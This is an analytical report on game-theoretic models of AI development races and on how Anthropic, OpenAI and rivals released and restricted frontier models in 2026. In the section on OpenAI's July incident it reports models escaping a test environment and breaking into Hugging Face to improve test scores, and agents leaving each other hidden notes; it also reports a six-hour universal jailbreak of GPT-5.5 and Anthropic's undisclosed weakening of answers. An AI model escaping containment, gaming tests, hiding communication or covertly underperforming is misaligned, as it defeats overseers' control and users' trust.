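In all the safety models so far except that of Stafford and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September, let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Firm *i*'s capability, A<sub>i</sub>, rises at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). At each moment the firm's profit is

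exp(αA<sub>i</sub> − βA<sub>j</sub>),

where A<sub>j</sub> is the rival's capability. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* (between 0 and 1). There is no danger while the capability frontier, meaning the more capable firm's level, is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the likelihood of disaster per unit of time, can grow with the distance above the threshold, but in the simplest case it is a constant λ. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

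Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, let the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.3, and treat all the rates as annual. These are invented numbers. The firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), or 0.1 a year, so each firm is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow twice as fast, at 0.2 a year, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate. Each firm is then worth

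1/(*r* − α + β + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's results to five values of λ. Its last column gives the longest deployment lag at which joint pacing can survive, which is 6.7 when λ is 0.05 and 4 when λ is 0.15.

| Hazard λ | Value if both race (5 if both pace) | Equilibria with no lag | Longest lag for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Only racing | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing | 0.7 years |
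| 0.15 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | Only pacing | Any |

The column of equilibria lists Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the current safety threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan from any starting point. "Only racing" and "only pacing" refer to the two standard plans that Fudenberg and Koh compare, so more complicated equilibria may also exist.

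When λ is 0.05, a firm that races gets at least 6.7 whatever its rival does. It would get only 5 from pacing, so no threat can make it pace. This holds whenever λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.10 here.

When λ is 0.15, both firms prefer pacing, because it is worth 5 to each and racing is worth 4. Pacing is an equilibrium because a firm that sped up would set off a race. But racing is also an equilibrium. If firm A is sure that firm B will race whatever happens, slowing to the pacing speed doesn't reduce the risk of disaster, because B's capability becomes the frontier. A's profits also grow more slowly and B's progress reduces them, so A's value falls from 4 to 2. A therefore races, and B does too for the same reason. Neither firm can move to the better equilibrium alone, which makes this a version of the stag hunt.

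Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard λ is above (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25. This depends on one firm being ahead, because a leader controls the frontier and can remove the danger by itself, until the follower catches up, by slowing to the threshold. The leader gives up 0.25 a year in growth by doing so, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that. Slowing down together is worthwhile above a hazard of only 0.10, because each firm also avoids 0.15 a year of damage from the other's progress.

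In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race at first, but if the danger is great enough and safety is not too far behind, it then slows until the follower catches up, after which both pace. A leader may prefer to keep racing even when it gains little by doing so. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows down for a rival that will never pace ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing.

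In the model, a jump could also end restraint. If λ is 0.15 and two level firms end up above the threshold, they will pause only if safety needs less than about a year to catch up. If it needs longer, they race on even in the pacing equilibrium, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while they waited. Faster research could also end restraint. If AI assistance raised the firms' top speed by 40% and safety progressed no faster, the value of racing would rise from 4 to 5.9 and pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. If safety work also sped up by 40%, pacing would remain one.

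The results depend on how the hazard changes with distance above the threshold, as well as on its size. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two boundaries to 0.04 and 0.10, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at λ = 0.15. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, even very fast safety progress cannot always rule out racing, because a small overshoot is almost harmless.

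### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, *L*, to the model, so a firm's new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after that delay. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but never catches up.

In the example with λ = 0.15, the value of cheating is 10 − 6e<sup>−0.1*L*</sup>, where *L* is the lag in years. This is 4 with no lag, 4.6 with a one-year lag and 5.6 with a three-year lag. Pacing is worth 5, so it breaks down once the lag is longer than about 1.8 years. When the hazard is greater, pacing can hold with a longer lag, because the cheater is more likely to suffer a disaster before it can enjoy its lead.

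With any lag at all, mutual racing is an equilibrium however high the hazard, though Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to resident evaluators such as METR.

This version assumes, too optimistically, that hidden AI models are harmless until the firm deploys them. METR published a report in May 2026 on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, so at least one evaluator thinks the danger can begin earlier. If it does, a long lag before deployment hides some of the risk as well as the firm's lead.

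### The dispute over transparency

Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy in some circumstances, while Fudenberg and Koh recommend openness, but they are mostly discussing different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one choice. They have no later chance to reward caution or punish haste, so news that a rival is close can only push them to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, firms keep watching what their rivals do, and a firm that stops showing restraint can expect a response.

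*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) shows that even this second kind of openness can backfire. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If each firm knows that the other is rational, faster detection helps. Both firms always stop eventually when detection is fast, but racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium when detection is very slow, because a firm that stopped first would wait too long for its rival to follow.

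Stopping the race becomes harder when each firm fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Two firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, but if detection is fast, each is tempted to keep racing until it sees the other stop, because it loses little by waiting. If both reason this way, neither stops. If detection is faster still, a firm gains enough from its rival's quick response to make stopping first worthwhile.

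In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can no longer stop together once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Between those two points, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In the example, faster detection causes this setback only when the firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection does not remove the chance to stop.

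Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the effect of inspection depends instead on the stage of the race. Early on, inspection can reassure the leader that its rival is far from deploying a powerful system, so the leader can be careful. Near the end, inspection may reveal that the rival is about to succeed, and a frightened follower may then deploy an unsafe system first. Tan makes this argument only in words, and the equations have no term for information, so it is a conjecture about the model rather than a result of it.

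Transparency about conduct looks more useful today than secrecy about capability. Developers release models every few months and others test them quickly, so the leading firms already know roughly how close they are. They don't know what their rivals are building internally, which is where a firm would speed up in secret. The remaining case for secrecy about capability is strongest if firms come to believe that a small lead will decide the whole competition.

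### Can the size of the disaster deter a race?

Tan, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, says that it cannot. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at every mental task. The system is worth V and works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

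- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 1,000 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. A player then prefers to lead once V is above 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy despite expecting a loss. At V = 100, the leader expects −130 and the follower expects −200, so each would rather lead. A larger D makes the region wider.

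A player's belief that it is more cautious than its rival makes this worse. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, and the harm from a disaster (D) is 1,000, it gains 50 just by keeping the rival from going first, so it would deploy even a commercially worthless system. Because this gain grows with D, a smaller disaster that taught everyone to fear AGI more could speed up such a race. Tan reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their part in the race by claiming to be safer or more responsible than the alternatives.

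Roussel and colleagues (May 2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely. In their model of a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with low technological uncertainty (0.1), a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches 1.6, and a mutual race stops being stable once C reaches 8.9. If the uncertainty doubles to 0.2, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues, since cutting corners is less tempting when it is less likely to decide the race.

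If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states take the same precautions, the same formulas imply that it prefers to pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The follower won't join a pause until C reaches about 3.6, so there is a wide range in which the leader pauses while the follower races on.

The two models differ mainly in what happens if a player waits. Tan's player chooses only between leading and following, so somebody always deploys and the chance of catastrophe is the same either way. If both players could wait, each would get 0 in the example above, which is much better than −130. A player that trusted its rival to wait would then wait too. Tan acknowledges that the model treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and compares it with work on choices before a race begins. The cancellation is correct algebra, but it applies to players who have already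 given up on restraint and cannot show that they were right to do so.

Roussel and colleagues err in the other direction and make a pause look too attractive, particularly to the leading state. In their model, a pause removes all risk, and a state that pauses can still win the race. If both states pause, they get a safe superintelligence and lose nothing by waiting. A real moratorium could last for years without solving the safety problem, and each government would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

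Tan's remedies show how much premature deployment depends on the winner taking everything. In the example, sharing the prize would stop fear of losing from causing premature deployment only if the follower received about 49% of it. A financial penalty on whoever deploys an unsafe system would have to be 2,000, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral for a global catastrophe.

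### Which assumptions fit the present?

The assumption that the winner takes everything has so far fit the AI market badly. Several developers earn large and growing revenues, and leads over the nearest rival have lasted months at most. Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, in which a rival's progress reduces a company's profit without wiping it out, is closer to what companies have experienced. Governments may still act on the expectation that a later, larger jump will settle the contest, so Tan's model could describe their behaviour even if that expectation is wrong.

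Most of the models also have only two players, and only the winner or the firm at the frontier creates danger. This fits loss of control better than hacking, because an open-weight model several months behind the frontier can still help criminals. Slowing the leader is therefore not enough to remove the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a case where the loser's precautions matter too. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, giving winner and loser equal influence on safety cuts the precautions each takes by up to 45%, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. The same incentive could weaken precautions in a competition with many followers.

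Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is also doubtful. Developers do much of the safety research themselves, often on their most advanced models, so a pause could slow that work or free people and computing power for it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the boundaries between the model's three regions shift as *g* changes.

The biggest gap in these models is the hazard, since nobody has measured λ or C. The surveys that Roussel and colleagues rely on show that researchers disagree widely about it. Firms in the same race may therefore believe they are in different regions of the model. A developer that puts λ at 0.05 will race whatever it thinks of its rivals, while one that puts it at 0.15 will hold back if it trusts them.

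The stated views of some developers fit the middle region. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence about the payoffs, because a firm that intended to race could make them as easily as one that wanted to stop. Still, the obstacle Amodei described is the one that Fudenberg and Koh's model would lead one to expect. A follower in these models can only race, slow down or drop out. The models leave out attack, which is also an option for a state that fears a rival's lead, and which bargaining models of preventive war cover separately.

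## How do rival AI developers respond?

A real developer that falls behind has more options than the follower in a formal model. It can sell to customers whom the leader turns away, specialise, copy the leader's model, give its own model away, or ask the government for limits that would also apply to the leader. Something like each of these happened in 2026, and Anthropic reacted. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing their strongest models in much the same way.

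### What a developer can do when it falls behind

Speeding up is the most obvious response and the hardest to document, because companies rarely admit to bringing a release forward. OpenAI must have nearly finished GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its release is not a clear example. The best-documented case is Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June, when GPT-5.5 was already on sale. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it wanted a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It does not mention competition as a reason for the haste, though competition was plainly one.

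OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.5 shows the advantage of selling more widely. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, anyone could use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or build it into their own software, while Anthropic still turned most customers away. In May, OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, through a programme called Daybreak. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI reserved this highest tier for specialised work under controlled conditions.

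Chinese developers have copied American models by distillation, and Anthropic built Fable 5 to resist it. When AI systems called classifiers flag a request as possible distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thought Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. But a model that Moonshot released in October matched Mythos 5 on British hacking tests.

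Moonshot then gave away that model's weights in November. A follower that does this loses some sales but attracts users who want a model that no supplier can withdraw. Anthropic's customers had seen that risk on 12 June, when the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an order from the US government. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, used a Chinese model running on its own machines to respond to a break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). These cases show why Moonshot's offer was attractive, but they do not prove that the company was reacting to the American lead.

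Limits on all AI developers would hold back the leader too, so rivals that are behind could benefit from them. After the July break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, when it had a good claim to be ahead, so asking for limits is weak evidence that a company is behind. A rival can also benefit from limits it didn't ask for. OpenAI expanded Daybreak in June while Anthropic's two models were still offline, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*.

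### Restricted release and general release

In April the two companies seemed to have opposite policies. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI argued that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The difference narrowed over the summer.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mythos Preview for chosen partners | GPT-5.5 for the public, GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted users |
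| June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted users | GPT-5.5 in partners' security products |
| August | – | GPT-5.6-Cyber for some Daybreak members; release of its next model, Astra, delayed |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 for the public, Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners | Plan to release Astra publicly, with advanced hacking skills for testers first |

Anthropic and OpenAI both settled on a guarded model for the public and a less guarded one for people they trust. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division for their successors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day, describes a plan to give a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking skills, and later to include more defenders through Daybreak.

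Anthropic and OpenAI still differ in how they reach defenders. Anthropic began with organisations that would mostly repair their own software. OpenAI relies more on security companies to bring its models to their customers. Its June partner programme let these companies build GPT-5.5 into products and services, and more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, joined a related effort to fix reported flaws, according to ITPro. In August OpenAI added partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, and gave some members a model less likely to refuse risky tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. This approach reaches more defenders, but OpenAI has to rely on more intermediaries to prevent misuse.

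Withholding a model does less to limit attackers once a rival sells a similar one, because they lose only the difference between the withheld model and the best one they can get. By May, attackers without access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview could use GPT-5.5 if they could defeat its safeguards. AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that made GPT-5.5 comply with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution.

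That goes too far, I would say, only if the months after GPT-5.5's release were useful, and they seem to have been.

Anthropic used the time it gained by withholding Mythos Preview to strengthen its safeguards. Participants in an external bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ too much to rank their safeguards precisely. Withholding Mythos Preview also kept others from training their models on its answers and copying any advantage it had over GPT-5.5. After a rival's release, therefore, holding back a model protects the public less directly and mostly gives the developer time to prepare a safer version.

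### Prices, customers and revenue

Prices fell quickly. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both June models, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks would now cost between $1,000 and $5,000 at list prices. Competition from GPT-5.5 may have forced the cut, but the new model may also have been cheaper to run.

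Anthropic still expected more demand than it could serve. It included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which it planned to charge subscribers by use until it had more computing capacity. Early customers described large savings. For example, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic selected these testimonials for its launch, so they show why customers might pay, not how much a typical customer gains. Anthropic also announced a deal under which Tata Consultancy Services would provide Claude to 50,000 employees, but the deal covers Claude in general, not Fable 5 specifically.

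The effect on revenue is harder to isolate because Anthropic was already growing rapidly before Mythos. Todd reports that its revenue grows tenfold a year, which means it doubles about every three and a half months. Revenue can therefore rise a lot during even a short lead for reasons unrelated to that lead.

Investors also had reason to care about the lead, because Anthropic had confidentially filed for a public sale of shares just over a week before it launched Fable 5, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The clearest market reaction to the jump itself is still the fall in security companies' shares after the March leak. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so many people besides the developers have a stake in continued progress.

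### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the Mythos announcement. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Competition had therefore weakened Anthropic's commitment before rivals could react to Mythos.

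Anthropic argues in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore makes some of its promises conditional on what its competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
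| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that case | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is nearly level with a careless competitor, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to the company. The first promise is weaker still because it depends on "clear evidence". Rivals hide their unreleased models, and Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure about them.

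"Highly capable" here refers to the automation of AI research, so hacking skill alone would not trigger these clauses. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for such automation. The July wording of the first promise would require it to delay only if it also had clear evidence of a lead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 4, so the main constraint is its judgement about overall risk.

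*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all consider risk relative to rivals' models. This can make sense because a strict safeguard does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But to judge this, a company needs to know how capable the other model is and how weak its protections are, and it may not know either.

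Developers tightened some of their commitments. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, and in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of them. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025, and on 17 April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels to track. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability. Companies have added more reporting and testing while keeping, or in Anthropic's case regaining, the freedom to continue.

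### Keeping the best model for research

A developer whose model speeds up AI research has a reason not to sell it, since rivals could use it to speed up their own research and narrow the developer's lead. Serving customers also takes up chips that the developer's researchers could use, and distillers can use customer accounts to train their own models on the model's outputs. But sales pay for more chips, and customers may leave for a rival that does sell its best model. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, so the model was of considerable value to its own staff.

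Anthropic tried to sell Fable 5 while withholding its full help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. It disclosed in the accompanying safety document that the model would give weaker help with this work without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

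AI researchers objected to the limits within hours. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was still using its top model to advance the frontier while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also obstruct AI research on diseases. The next day Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, but it kept them.

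The change protects honest researchers from building on answers that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, but it also lets competitors see exactly when to switch to another model. Howard's objection still applies, because Anthropic can use the unrestricted model for its own research. Only a small share of traffic is affected, but a few requests from a frontier developer could matter more to the race than millions from ordinary customers.

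### OpenAI's July incident

Using models internally also carries risks. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would improve their test results. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also entered four other services. OpenAI staff later disclosed that the company's AI agents had left one another notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about.

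OpenAI immediately restricted risky research work, then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The break-in cannot account for the whole delay, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, which took no part in the break-in, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, while the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it.

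The incident raised the cost of weak internal precautions. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the incident. New monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Before July, OpenAI had focused such monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

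Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, its researchers were running models with weaker safeguards than its customers had. The incident is also a counterexample to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about hidden models.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies claimed in a petition that summer that no developer can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did slow down alone, but its pause was too short to test the claim properly. It lasted only weeks, while leads over the nearest rival last up to a few months.

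The pause was also partial, because OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls during August. Its 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after restarting the large run. OpenAI could reply that the rating had been provisional and that it had specified new controls. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was already rewriting the framework when its strictest rule first became relevant, which makes the rule harder for outsiders to enforce.

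### Are the warnings marketing?

Altman had dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as marketing, yet by September OpenAI was describing Astra's hacking ability in similarly grave terms and restricting access to it. This could mean that OpenAI had come to share the concern, or that it had noticed such warnings are effective marketing. OpenAI could make the same statements in either case, so independent tests and decisions against its commercial interest are better evidence.

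The results from AISI and Epoch AI are evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, but a true warning can still be good advertising. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic began selling a public version less than three months after judging all existing safeguards insufficient. This timeline is consistent with a publicity campaign, but also with Anthropic having improved its safeguards and seen a competitor selling a similar model.

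Some critics instead suspect that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview widely. Its rationing of Fable 5 in June makes this plausible, and with a shortage, Anthropic would have given up less by releasing the model cautiously. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic then blocked most biology and chemistry requests on a model it was selling to everyone, since the blocks annoyed paying customers and the replacement answers still used computing power. Delaying Astra also hurt OpenAI, but a company might accept some delay to avoid another public break-in.

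The Fable 5 limits are the best evidence for the charge that warnings create barriers to entry, because they directly hindered people building competing models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the limits strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic had both a stated safety reason and a commercial reason for the limits, which cost it almost nothing in sales. They had little visible effect on the strongest competitors. OpenAI was already close behind, and Moonshot still caught up with Mythos 5.

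## Who gets access first, and what is a head start worth?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave chosen organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Giving a model to chosen organisations before, or instead of, the public is called staged access. Anthropic's own staff used the model first. In February they began using an early version to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse (Anthropic, 2026).

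| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Details |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's own staff | Searched open-source software |
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Many partners had already used the model for several weeks |
| April | The UK's AI Security Institute | Tested the model; British intelligence agencies got access through it |
| Spring, exact date not public | The US National Security Agency (NSA) | Not among the partners Anthropic named |
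| 1 June (press report) | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | First EU body to get access |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first |

Two of these entries rest on unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was using the model even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) said that ENISA was about to join, so it may have started later than 1 June.

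CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American government networks and infrastructure, had to wait for access, as did most operators of essential services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Those sectors waited eight weeks, and GPT-5.5 came out less than four weeks into that wait. A hospital could still benefit in April if one of its software suppliers was a partner, but it could not use the model to search its own systems.

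Unauthorised people also gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. This is less serious than theft of the model's parameters, because whoever runs the servers can cut off an intruder. Giving more partners access gets more software repaired, but it also makes access harder to police, because each partner brings its own employees and contractors.

### Four steps from flaw to repair

A flaw in a widely used program exists in every copy of it, so one repair by the maker protects everyone who installs the update and leaves later attackers fewer holes to find. Defenders need a head start because an attacker only has to find a flaw and exploit it, while they have four things to do:

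1. **Find the flaw.** By 22 May Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic reported. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.
2. **Verify it.** Somebody has to reproduce the fault and judge how serious it is. Six outside security firms did most of this work. Of the first 1,752 high- or critical-rated findings checked, 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.
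3. **Write the patch.** The software's maintainers design, test and release a repair. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that is sooner.
4. **Install it.** Users have to update their own machines, and neither the finder nor the maintainer can usually make them do it.

The model greatly sped up the first step. It can also help with the others, and many partners use it to write patches, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points to research in which AI-written patches introduced new flaws, so people still need to review them. In May Anthropic said that progress was now limited by verification, disclosure and patching. Its original budget, which included up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, was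 better suited to the first step. In June it promised to shift its support gradually towards repairs.

### A worked example

Suppose defenders report 10,000 flaws on day 0 and software makers patch half of the remainder every *h* days. The number still open after *t* days is

10,000 × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

These numbers are invented, but the two arrival dates in the table are close to real ones. AISI published its first GPT-5.5 results about 24 days after the April announcement. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and day 180 falls early in that month.

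| Time to patch half the remainder | Open if a rival model arrives on day 24 | Open if it arrives on day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 3,300 | 2 |
| 45 days | 6,900 | 625 |
| 90 days | 8,300 | 2,500 |

The formula depends only on the ratio of the lead to the patching time, so halving the patching time has the same effect as doubling the lead. This is useful to know because a developer has little control over when its rivals catch up.

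The totals make the defenders' position look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one way in. A company's systems might contain ten of the 10,000 flaws. If makers patch half the remaining flaws every 45 days, each flaw has a one-in-sixteen chance of still being open on day 180. The chance that at least one of the ten is open is 1 − (15/16)<sup>10</sup>, or 48%. It is 94% if patching half takes 90 days, and about 0.2% if it takes 15 days.

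Publishing a patch can help attackers, although the example so far also treats a flaw as closed once a patch exists. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out the flaw. This is much easier than searching the whole program, and the resulting attack works on any machine still running the old version. A capable AI model also makes the comparison faster.

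If makers patch at the 45-day rate, and half of the machines still missing a published patch install it every 45 days, the average machine is exposed to 10,000 × (1 + *x*)e<sup>−*x*</sup> flaws on day *t*, where *x* is 0.693*t*/45. That is about 9,500 flaws on day 24 and 2,400 on day 180. About 1,700 of those 2,400 already have a published patch, so after a long head start most of the remaining danger comes from flaws that attackers can find by studying patches. Automatic updates would reduce this danger more than another month's lead would.

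### What partners found and what they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Nobody has published how many of these the partners have fixed, because most are in the partners' own products. The individual reports are encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Anthropic's account doesn't include how many Cloudflare fixed.

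The count of discoveries later grew much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate could be too high if the partners who answered had used the model most.

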